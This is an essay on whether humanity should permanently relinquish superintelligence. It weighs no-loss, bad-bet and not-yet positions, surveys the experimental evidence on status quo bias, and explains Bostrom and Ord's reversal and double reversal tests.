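# The reversal test, status quo bias and the case for giving up superintelligence

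## What it would mean to give up superintelligence for good

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds at essentially all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to negotiating treaties. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Many scientists and public figures want to stop them, mostly because they fear that nobody could control it. A smaller group suspects that humanity could go without superintelligence for ever and be no worse off.

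Relinquishing superintelligence means deciding never to build it. The term comes from Bill Joy, a computer scientist who argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up whole lines of research into genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Delaying until certain conditions hold is a different policy, though the two look alike during the delay.

Philosophers had already argued over a similar refusal in the debate about human enhancement. In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) ask people who oppose raising human intelligence whether they would favour lowering it and, if not, why the present level should be the best one. They want to expose status quo bias, a tendency to prefer an option because it is the present state of affairs. People who would give up superintelligence make different claims, and whether the question also challenges them depends on which claim they make.

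### Three claims

Let S be the value of a future without superintelligence, G the value of a future in which superintelligence goes well, D the value of one in which it ends in disaster, and p the probability of disaster if somebody builds it. The expected value of building it is then (1 − p)G + pD.

- **The no-loss claim:** S ≥ G. A future without superintelligence is at least as good as one in which superintelligence goes well.
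- **The bad-bet claim:** G > S > (1 − p)G + pD. Superintelligence that went well would be better than going without, but the danger makes the attempt worth less than abstaining.
- **The not-yet claim:** waiting beats both building now and never building. Write p₀ for the probability of disaster today and p₁ for a lower one after years of safety research. Then (1 − p₁)G + p₁D, minus whatever the delay costs, exceeds both (1 − p₀)G + p₀D and S.

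The no-loss claim and the bad-bet claim have different implications if there is no danger. When p is zero, whoever builds superintelligence is certain to get G. On the no-loss claim, there is still no reason to build it, because G is no greater than S. On the bad-bet claim, the objection disappears. Suppose S is 1, G is 10 and D is 0. Building is then worth 0.5 at a 95 per cent chance of disaster, 1 at 90 per cent and 5 at 50 per cent, so it is better than abstaining whenever the chance is below 90 per cent. The bad-bet claim therefore supports giving up superintelligence *for good* only if we also assume that p will stay above the break-even point however much people learn, or that nobody could ever know it had dropped below.

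S is an average over everything that might happen to a civilisation that never builds superintelligence, not the present continued indefinitely. Some of those futures contain cures found with narrower tools, and others contain nuclear war or an engineered plague. Bostrom emphasised the bad ones when he spoke to UnHerd in 2023. If humanity develops advanced biotechnology, then nanotechnology, then superintelligence, it has to survive three dangers in turn, but if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could handle the other two. Anyone who puts S close to G therefore has to be hopeful about how a world without superintelligence would cope, as well as sceptical about what superintelligence could add.

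### Most opponents say "not yet"

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Bloomberg Law covered it under the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. They ask for a prohibition, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Because they give conditions for lifting the prohibition, the signatories are saying "not yet" rather than "never", although they set no date and the public might never give its support.

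Signatories nonetheless describe the Statement quite differently. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, collected some of their reasons for signing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, spoke of what it would take to advance safely *toward* superintelligence. Yet a signatory writing in Asia Times contrasted it with a temporary pause and called it a global ban. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both judged superintelligence "completely unnecessary", since controllable tools could cure diseases and solve practical problems. Their remark is about S. They think that with good enough tools, the world without superintelligence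 gets most of what people wanted from superintelligence. This leans toward the no-loss claim, but both men also appeal to the danger, and neither puts a value on what the tools could not provide.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out what a prohibition might involve. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. The halt would be temporary, lasting until the critical problems of aligning such systems with human interests are solved,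 "potentially decades". The researchers admit that the agreement forgoes beneficial capabilities, but they rest their case on the size of p, arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded that institute, and Nate Soares, its president, are about as pessimistic as anyone in the debate. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the claim in its title. Even so, they don't want humanity to give up superintelligence for good. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to the book, they write that they would "consider it a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and that "now or never" is a false dichotomy. In symbols, they put p near 1 for anyone who builds soon and G far above S. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on how long people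 alive today should want to wait, notes a tension between their proposal for a treaty of unlimited duration and their apparent support for building superintelligence eventually.

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, is harder to place. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls on governments to "close the Gates" to superintelligence and also to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that combines high autonomy, broad scope and the skill of top human experts. He often writes as if the closure should be permanent. Superhuman AI, he argues, would be a second species on Earth and then a replacement for ours, and even in the best outcome people would become "spoiled children" because machines would think, plan and decide for them. That last worry lowers G itself, even if there are no accidents, and taken far enough it would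 lead to the no-loss claim. But his executive summary allows that humanity may eventually choose to build more sovereign systems, which he hopes would be "wise and powerful benefactors", once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely. His closing pages also keep the option open after a global dialogue. He therefore belongs in the not-yet camp, though his arguments support the no-loss camp more than any other member's do.

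### Who thinks nothing would be lost?

H.F. makes something close to the no-loss claim in a January 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. The post describes a future in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than about ten thousand years. Nobody develops AGI, uploads a mind or extends life much beyond what medicine already allows, and everyone ages and dies within about a century. H.F. reports that most effective altruists consider such a future suboptimal. H.F. asks why people cannot accept the human condition as it was and, later in the thread, what would be wrong with a sustainable existence on Earth for us and our descendants.

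Much of the case that follows is about risk. H.F. argues that the surest protection against hostile AI is never to invent it, and that even the certain collapse of civilisation without AGI would be preferable to AGI with more than a 5 per cent chance of extinction, because people have recovered from collapses before. This is a bad-bet argument, but other replies bear on G. H.F. holds that to be human is to be "biological, mortal, and Earthbound", so a universe full of flourishing digital minds would still be the end of humanity. H.F. also gives suffering much more weight than happiness and expects larger populations to bring more suffering.

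The appeal to suffering also counts against the future H.F. prefers. One commenter offered H.F. a choice between nothing at all for ever and a perfect utopia that lasts for ever but includes one second of mild headache. H.F. chose nothing, fearing that worse suffering might emerge later. When reminded that the example ruled this out, H.F. found the utopia more attractive but still thought nothingness the more rational choice. Ten thousand years of ordinary human life contain far more pain than one headache. If avoiding pain settles the matter, H.F.'s preferred future is also worse than an empty planet, yet H.F. regards extinction as uniquely tragic. The claim about what it is to be human supports H.F.'s position better, since it would lower G without lowering S.

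Another commenter replied that the world H.F. describes would not be terrible, but that a world with the new technologies would be much better. This is probably the majority view on that forum. On 15 January H.F. added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic. That change concerns feasibility and does not affect the comparison between S and G.

### The bioconservative background

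Bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to alter basic human capacities even when it is medically safe, developed a related line of reasoning earlier and more fully than H.F. Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist, defended the dignity of a life with natural limits, including mortality, in *Life, Liberty, and the Defense of Dignity* (2002). In *Our Posthuman Future*, published the same year, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could change. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, argued in *Enough* (2003) that people in rich countries have already gained most of what technology can usefully give them, and that engineering their children would take the meaning out of human effort.

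McKibben himself extended the argument to machines, discussing robotics and nanotechnology alongside genetic engineering. Bostrom and Ord list the harms that critics expect from more intelligent people: they might grow bored, compete harder, invent deadlier weapons or oppress everybody else. Each worry can be restated about machines, and the fear of oppression becomes more pressing when the more intelligent party is not human. H.F. makes the link explicitly, tracing AGI and life extension to the same "rejection of our natural limits".

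The tradition's objections purely to tampering with human nature do not apply to superintelligence, though, because a superintelligence need not alter any genes. Its concern for the circumstances of human life, such as having work that matters, facing death, and being the ones who decide, still applies. Bostrom and Ord also remark that it is sometimes hard to tell whether Kass objects to the effects of an intervention or to the mere fact that people intervene. An objection to the mere fact of intervening might be sound, but it gives no reason to think that S is as great as G, because it is not about outcomes.

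### Forgone potential as a catastrophe

Bostrom and Ord think that falling permanently short of what humanity could become is itself an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction, which directly contradicts the no-loss claim. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), he explains that losing this potential means getting "locked into a bad set of futures", which could be extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. He adds that keeping humanity for ever as it is now "may also squander our legacy, relinquishing the greater part of our ...". Bostrom told UnHerd that it would be "tragic" never to develop advanced AI, since in his view every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence. He had also begun to worry about a "permafrost" in which stigma makes a ban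 permanent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, remarked of the interview in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that most of the people he knows who worry about existential risk share this view. People can hold it without wanting to rush. According to a summary of his views, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence.

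Whether relinquishment would destroy humanity's potential depends on how potential is measured, which Ord leaves open. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out two ways to measure it. Potential might be the value of the best future still open, or it might be the expected value of the future if people followed the best possible policy. With the earlier numbers (S at 1, G at 10, D at 0 and p at 95 per cent), relinquishment reduces the value of the best open future from 10 to 1, a loss of nine-tenths. On the second measure, if the only policies are to build now or never, potential is already 1, because abstaining beats a gamble worth 0.5. Giving up superintelligence then loses nothing. But if people could also wait until p had fallen to 20 per cent, and the delay itself caused no loss, the best policy would be worth 8 and relinquishment would lose seven-eighths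 of that. On this measure, the loss therefore depends on whether waiting makes superintelligence safer, which the not-yet camp expects and a permanent version of the bad-bet claim has to deny.

A future without superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe even if it suited the people living in it. Ord's typology, as the EA Forum summarises it, includes "desired dystopias", which most or all of their inhabitants want. But the label doesn't fit H.F.'s world well. Ord describes a dystopia as a civilisation in a terrible form, "with little or no value", and most people would place great value on ten thousand years of tolerable human lives. Such a world is a catastrophe only in comparison with what it gives up. The loss could still matter if it fell short of an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that lesser events can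 also have effects that persist over astronomical timescales.

Defenders of the no-loss claim dispute this comparison. Someone who thinks S is at least as great as G will deny that any potential has been lost, and calling the result a catastrophe gives that person no new reason to think otherwise. Ord intends "humanity" to cover any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, but this does not help, because H.F. would reply that those agents are somebody else. The no-loss claim still needs its own defence. Longer lives, deeper knowledge and fewer diseases have counted as improvements up to now, and anyone who holds that S ≥ G has to explain why further gains of the same sort, on the scale that superintelligence might bring, would add nothing on balance.

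## Status quo bias and the evidence for it

Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias in people who would keep intelligence at its present level, because psychologists have often found that people favour whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord define the bias as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2015) uses the term more broadly, for a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, whether or not that is rational. The disposition need not be a person's only motive, and people may not be aware of it.

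Nebel suggests checking for status quo bias by asking whether you would still prefer an outcome if you learned that it was not the status quo. If you wouldn't, that is good evidence that you have the bias. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its recipe with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings, and customers objected to losing the old drink. If the company had been selling the sweeter drink all along, probably few of them would have asked for the less sweet one.

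People can also have good reasons to keep what they have. Nebel mentions the cost of switching (as with the United States and the metric system), uncertainty about the alternative, and the effort of deciding again each time. Someone moved by these reasons does not have the bias in Bostrom and Ord's sense. Nebel also argues that the bias is sometimes rational, because existing things of value may deserve extra weight. So if people who make the no-loss claim have the bias, Bostrom and Ord can conclude that they are wrong, while Nebel would still want to know whether a deeper reason supports their preference. To check, he would ask them whether they would still think S at least as great as G if they had grown up in a world where superintelligence had been going well for generations.

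### Investments, mugs and electricity

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser ran the first controlled experiments on status quo bias, reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. In one question, the student inherits from a great-uncle and chooses among a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read that the uncle had left money. Others read that he had left a portfolio with a large part already in one of the four investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing. When the uncle left money, 32 per cent of students chose municipal bonds. The share was 47 per cent when he left municipal bonds and 21 per cent when he left one of the other investments. The groups were small (the 47 per cent is nine students out of nineteen),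 but the same ordering appeared for 17 of the 24 options in the four-choice questions.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled their data to estimate the size of the effect. If a share *n* of people would choose an option when nothing is the status quo, then about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and 0.83*n* when something else is. Two equally popular candidates would therefore finish 59 to 41 if one were the incumbent. Being the status quo adds about 0.17(1 − *n*) to an option's share, which is largest for unpopular options and falls to zero for an option everyone would choose. The bias was also weaker in people with stronger preferences. It may therefore have a large effect when people compare distant futures they have barely thought about, and much less effect on people with settled views.

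Another of their questions is similar to the one Bostrom and Ord later put to critics of enhancement. Students imagined running a consulting firm. Some started in an old building and stated how much more rent they would pay to move to a newer, better-placed one. The rest started in the new building and stated what discount they would need to move to the old one. The landlord of the building they moved to would cover the moving costs, so both groups should have put the same value on the difference between the buildings. On a common base, students who started in the old building valued it at about 10 per cent of the rent, and those who started in the new one valued it at about 22 per cent.

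Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students who had filled in a questionnaire received either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar, at random, and could then swap by raising a card marked "Trade". About half should have received the gift they liked less, yet about 90 per cent kept what they had. Psychologists call this the endowment effect: people value a thing more once it belongs to them. Bostrom and Ord do not treat the effect as clear evidence of status quo bias, because the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and it is not irrational to keep a mug you are fond of.

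That explanation fits less well with a survey of Californian electricity customers, in which economists offered six combinations of price and reliability. Among households with very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose the service they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among households with unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose their own service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Some households may have arranged their lives around the supply they had, which would be a sensible reason to keep it, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a symmetrical result.

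Motorists made similar choices about their right to sue, according to *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021). When Pennsylvania drivers could get cheaper car insurance by giving up part of that right, 75 per cent kept it in full. In New Jersey, where drivers started with a restricted right and could pay for the full one, only 20 per cent did so.

### Which effects held up

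Xiao and colleagues reviewed this field evidence, then repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions in preregistered studies of 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They judged the original samples too small to measure the effects reliably. The bias appeared again when people divided a road-safety budget, chose investments or chose between jobs at different colleges, although several of the individual comparisons for investments and jobs were not statistically significant. It did not appear consistently when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues think this may be because changing the colour costs nothing and the buyer knows exactly what will arrive, whereas someone considering a new job could read unstated costs and risks into the question. If they are right, some of the apparent bias in the other questions is ordinary caution.

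The swapping effect also appears outside the university, though in a weaker form. For *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, Fehr and Kübler (2022) added an exchange to a long-running survey of German households. Interviewers gave people either a towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about five euros, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. Across some 2,800 decisions, 32 per cent of people swapped, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who swapped were more likely to move house within Germany over the following year, which suggests that the choice is related to larger decisions. Transparent Replications, a project that reruns recent psychology studies, also reproduced an endowment effect for information of no practical use.

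*Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou, 2021) reports an experiment in which students at St Andrews chose a lottery ticket and then played it for money. Among students offered a safer and a riskier ticket with the same average payout, 34 per cent took the riskier one. In a second group, which was also offered a third, inferior ticket, 45 per cent did. A third group saw the same three tickets but had already been given the riskier one, and 61 per cent kept it. The fairer comparison is between the last two groups, which saw the same tickets. The gap between them is 16 points, and the matching fall in the safer ticket's share narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Here the bias led people to take more risk, because they already held the riskier ticket.

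The effect varies in strength. *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect* describes an exchange experiment in which both French participants and Kanak participants, from the indigenous people of New Caledonia, tended to keep whichever object they were given, a pen or a box of sweets. The effect disappeared when the exchange followed Kanak custom. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* suggests that the bias may depend on how dissimilar the options are. A world with superintelligence would be very different from one without it, but the paper's laboratory experiment did not test choices of that size.

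### Loss aversion and other neighbours

Economists often explain status quo bias by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In Fehr and Kübler's account, someone who owns a towel and swaps it for a notebook feels both the gain of the notebook and the loss of the towel. Let λ be how many times more a loss counts than a gain, and let η be the weight of these feelings relative to the objects' usefulness. The owner will swap only if the notebook is worth at least (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) times as much as the towel. If η is 1 and losses count double, the notebook has to be worth one and a half times as much. Yet when Fehr and Kübler measured people's loss aversion separately, with hypothetical gambles, it did not predict who swapped. According to *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes*, people also differ in how they weigh gains and losses, so an explanation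 that assumes everyone is loss averse is too simple.

Loss aversion can operate even when no option is the status quo. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. In one version, programme A would save 200 people, and programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose A. In the other version, 400 people would die under programme C, and programme D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C, although it has the same outcome as A. Bostrom and Ord report that physicians and patients also changed their preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer when researchers described the results as deaths instead of survivals.

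The disease effect depends on describing the certain option only by the people saved or only by the people who die. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* covers a 2001 study in which James Druckman described that option in full, as 200 people saved and 400 dead, and the difference between the two versions disappeared. Stating both what a choice preserves and what it forgoes may likewise remove some of the distortion from discussions of superintelligence.

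Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over lesser harm caused by action. In most experiments, doing nothing also preserves the status quo, so omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias. In 1992 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron argued that much apparent status quo bias was really a preference for inaction, but Xiao and colleagues cite later evidence that the two biases operate independently. Companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so governments that want to keep the world as it is would have to act by passing laws, inspecting data centres and punishing violations. Omission bias would therefore lead people to let the companies continue, while status quo bias would lead them to support a ban.

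Finally, people tend to assume that what exists is good, and that what has existed for longer is better. Psychologists call these the existence and longevity biases. Either bias could make H.F.'s question, why people cannot accept the human condition as it was, sound more persuasive than it is. A long history can still be evidence that an arrangement works, as with an old bridge, so people show the longevity bias only when they value age more than that evidence justifies.

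### Choosing a whole life

A choice about the future of civilisation is more like the experience machine than like a choice about mugs or investments. In this thought experiment, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974, you float in a tank while a machine gives you any experiences you like, and you believe that they are real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the original story to 79 students, and 84 per cent chose reality.

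In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives had been a computer program and that they could now unplug. Among those told nothing about the life outside, 54 per cent chose reality. Only 13 per cent did so when told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison. Even when told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only half chose to leave. De Brigard concluded that people value their status quo, virtual or not. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine.

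Only 24 students received each version, so the 13 per cent is three people, and Weijers notes that De Brigard never gave any group Nozick's original story for comparison. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that people who unplug lose every relationship they have. A later experiment in Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) found that 42 per cent of Americans recruited online would enter a machine, but 68 per cent would do so if all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own. Some of De Brigard's students may therefore have had a better reason than inertia for staying, namely that they did not want to lose the people they knew.

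Weijers had also tried to remove the bias from the story. In his version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must settle in one of them for good. Fifty-five per cent of students thought he should choose the machine, about 40 points more than would enter Nozick's. Only 12 of those points came from removing the status quo. The rest came from choosing for a stranger and from removing distractions in the original wording. Because Boris would be much happier in the machine, Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made both lives equally happy and found that 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 said they would have done so. Together, the studies suggest that status quo bias affects judgements about whole ways of life, but that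 people who prefer reality also seem to value it for itself.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the people who refused the machine in Weijers's test of the original story rejected the story's terms, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. People comparing S with G may do the same when asked to suppose that superintelligence goes well. If they say that nothing would be lost by going without it while they are still picturing a disaster, they are defending the bad-bet claim.

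None of these researchers asked people about advanced AI. Their experiments give us reason to suspect status quo bias in someone who would give up superintelligence, but they cannot show that any particular person has it.

### Biases in favour of building

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that people they accuse of a bias against the new could "return fire" by accusing enthusiasts of a bias in favour of it. The experiments offer some support for that reply. In Weijers's 2018 study, people who were interested in virtual reality were less likely to refuse the experience machine, and so were people who had felt depressed during the previous week. Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so these links are tentative. They suggest that liking a technology or being unhappy with the present might lead a person to favour change without weighing it properly.

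The disease problem also shows that loss aversion does not always favour caution. When the question described deaths as losses, 78 per cent of people preferred the gamble. Similarly, someone who thinks of every death from cancer or old age as a loss that superintelligence might have prevented may accept a larger chance of disaster than someone who thinks of the people now alive as something to protect.

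People can be over-optimistic about G as well as p. Bostrom and Ord mention a durability bias: people overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last. Someone who imagines the joy of a world without disease may forget how quickly its inhabitants would take it for granted, although the same bias could make them overestimate how long people would grieve for what they had lost. The size of G affects how much danger seems acceptable. With S at 1 and D at 0 as before, the break-even chance of disaster is 1 − 1/G, so cutting G from 10 to 2 lowers it from 90 per cent to 50.

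Status quo bias can also favour building superintelligence, depending on what a person takes the status quo to be. Nebel notes that different outcomes may count as the status quo by different criteria, as when a cola drinker cares more about the brand than the taste. Superintelligence does not exist yet, but companies are racing to build it, and an engineer or investor may regard that race as the normal course of things and a ban as the disruption. The sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because one has already invested in it, would strengthen that feeling. They too can apply Nebel's check, by asking whether they would propose that somebody start building superintelligence if nobody were trying to.

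## How the reversal test and the double reversal test work

Laboratory evidence of status quo bias cannot show whether a particular critic of enhancement has it, so Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to check individual judgements. They consider only judgements about consequences, and leave open that an intervention might be wrong whatever its results. Even these judgements rest partly on intuition, because nobody can calculate all the long-run effects of making a population more intelligent, and people who knew them might still disagree about whether they were good on balance. Correcting a bias in that intuition may therefore help more than collecting further facts.

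### The reversal test, step by step

The test applies to any quantity that could go up or down.

1. Somebody judges that changing the quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. That person then considers changing the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If the person thinks this would also be bad overall, it is up to them to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters.
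4. If they cannot explain it, we have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord imagine a medically safe and affordable genetic treatment that would raise human intelligence. A critic thinks the consequences would be bad, perhaps because cleverer people would invent deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord then consider using some safe method to lower intelligence, which almost nobody thinks would be good. On Bioethics Bites, an Oxford podcast, Bostrom remarked that people would immediately call it a horrible idea to hand out a pill that made everyone slightly brain-damaged. A critic who thinks both changes would be bad must argue that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small step either way makes things worse, and explain why.

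The second step can also expose a weakness in the critic's reasons. Kean Birch, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, argued in 2005 that if all parents chose more intelligent children, the benefit would vanish because no child would gain an advantage over another. But if intelligence is worth having only as an advantage over others, lowering everyone's by the same amount would do no harm. A critic can consistently accept this and hold that the general level of intelligence doesn't matter. Anyone who rejects it must think that intelligence is good for something besides rank, and has to explain why more of it would not be better.

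### Why the present level is unlikely to be the best

Suppose a scale has 101 levels, numbered from 0 to 100, and a curve shows how good the consequences would be at each. The curve has three peaks, at 20, 55 and 90, and no flat stretches. From a peak, a step in either direction makes things worse. From any other level, a step in at least one direction makes things better. At 25 that step is down, and at 50 it is up. If our level had been picked at random, the probability that it was a peak would be 3/101, or about 3 per cent.

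The numbers are invented, and a more jagged curve would have more peaks. With ten peaks, the probability would be about 10 per cent. Bostrom and Ord need only the point that most levels are not peaks. Their argument is about small steps, and they concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes. The argument also doesn't show which direction is better. People who already agree that lowering intelligence would be bad have made that judgement themselves.

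The 3 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that nothing has pushed the quantity towards its best value, which is sometimes false. For example, Bostrom said on the podcast that he would oppose making human hearts larger or smaller, because evolution has probably matched the heart to the body. He passes the test because this explains why the present size should be close to the best one.

### What failing the test shows

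Before anyone asks the reversed question, critics and enthusiasts both rely on intuitions about the consequences. Once critics have rejected both directions, they have committed themselves to something improbable and need a reason to believe it. Bostrom and Ord therefore say that the burden of proof shifts to the critics. Critics need only offer "some good reason", and a good enough reason shifts the burden back. In the case of the heart, the burden falls on whoever wants to change its size.

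Failing the test is evidence that a person is biased. Suppose half of all people have a bias that makes them always reject both changes. The other half reject both 90 per cent of the time when the present level is a peak, and mistakenly reject both 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. On the scale with three peaks, the unbiased half reject both changes about 12 per cent of the time, so about 89 per cent of the people who reject both are biased.

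People who are biased may still be right about the present level. In this example, learning that a randomly chosen person rejects both changes raises the probability that we are at a peak from 3 per cent to about 5, because that person might be one of the few who judged soundly. If we then learn that the person is biased, the probability returns to 3 per cent but falls no lower, because a biased person would have given the same answer wherever we were. Finding a bias removes one reason to believe a conclusion without giving us a reason to believe the opposite. The conclusion remains improbable only because peaks are rare, and an independent argument could outweigh that.

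Bostrom and Ord sometimes go further and write that once the bias is removed, the objections to cognitive enhancement turn out to be "extremely implausible". The test alone cannot establish this. Their verdict also depends on how well they rebut the particular reasons critics might give for staying at the present level.

The test also detects only one kind of bias. An enthusiast who would, without good reason, welcome more intelligence at any level never has to answer the third step. *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (Hofmann, 2020) uses the term "progress bias" for the various sources of unwarranted optimism about science and technology, and proposes a separate test to reduce it.

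The President's Council on Bioethics, a US government advisory body chaired by Leon Kass, came close to applying the reversal test to its own view. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, and asked whether, if so, the past century's increases in lifespan had already gone too far. It said that it would not favour shortening lives but did not regard the present average as ideal, and it did not pursue the question. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both shorter and longer maximum lifespans would be worse, it needs to give a convincing argument for the present one. The council could also have said that some other lifespan might be better but that the change would not be worth making, which would have required a different argument.

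### Answers that pass

Bostrom and Ord give several examples of people who can answer the test. Few doubt that metric units are better than American ones, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch, because the transition costs (the trouble of replacing all the tools, signs and habits) might outweigh the benefits. Someone who opposes the switch for this reason need not claim that American units are the best possible. Transition costs can justify staying at the current level even when another would be better.

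Making everyone four inches taller would be a similar case. Clothes, buildings and vehicles are sized for people's present height, and extra height would bring no obvious benefit to make up for replacing them. Bostrom and Ord say the example isn't meant to be realistic, since in practice populations grow taller through better nutrition.

The philosopher Michael Sandel can pass the reversal test in another way. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden", accepting children as they come. He seems to think it would be good to give parents less control over their children's traits, so he doesn't have to defend the present amount.

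Suppose only some people could have their intelligence enhanced. If they were rich, Bostrom and Ord would ask an egalitarian critic whether society would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. They don't expect many people to say yes. But if the people affected had exactly average welfare, a change in either direction would make society less equal, so the status quo would be a local optimum for equality. A critic who rejected both changes on grounds of equality alone would then be correct, although equality is only one of the things that matter.

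Bostrom and Ord doubt that transition costs could justify keeping intelligence where it is. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, legislators might want to revise tax codes, people might need harder games, and some parents would have children cleverer than themselves. But schools often rewrite curricula for trivial reasons, and clever children already grow up with less clever parents. Above all, the transition costs would occur only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

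By itself, that last point would justify any change with a steady benefit, because even a small benefit eventually adds up to more than any one-time cost. Switching to metric units, for example, would cost Americans once and benefit them for ever. We therefore have to ask how large the benefit is and how much weight to give gains in the distant future. Bostrom and Ord admit that weighing transition costs against long-term gains takes intuition, which status quo bias can distort. The double reversal test is their attempt to get round this difficulty.

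### The poisoned water supply

Like the simpler test, the double reversal test is for people who think that raising a quantity and lowering it would both be bad. They imagine that a natural factor is about to move the quantity in one direction, and consider whether it would be good to intervene to keep it where it is. If they think it would, they imagine a later time when the natural factor is about to disappear, and consider whether it would be good to reverse the intervention. If they think it would not, Bostrom and Ord conclude, there is a strong prima facie case (one that stands unless rebutted) that the intervention would be good even without the natural factor.

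In the example used for the double reversal test, a chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other water, and it will cause mild brain damage in everyone who drinks it. Scientists have just developed a safe, affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later the chemical is about to vanish, and people's brains will slowly heal. Because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than before the poisoning. Should they poison the water or have brain surgery to stay as they are?

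Suppose intelligence starts at 100, the poison lowers it by 5 and the therapy raises it by 5.

| Moment | Present level | Level if nobody acts | What most people would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poison arrives | 100 | 95 | Take the therapy and stay at 100 |
| The poison is about to vanish | 100 | 105 | Do nothing and rise to 105 |

"Status quo" can mean the present level, or it can mean what will happen if nobody acts. The two usually coincide, so it is hard to tell which one somebody is attached to, but the poison makes them differ. People attached to the present level would take the therapy and later put the poison back, while people attached to not intervening would refuse the therapy and let intelligence fall to 95. Most people would instead choose the higher level both times, first by taking the therapy and later by doing nothing. Since the therapy would also have raised intelligence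 to 105 had there been no poison, Bostrom and Ord argue that they should favour it in that case too.

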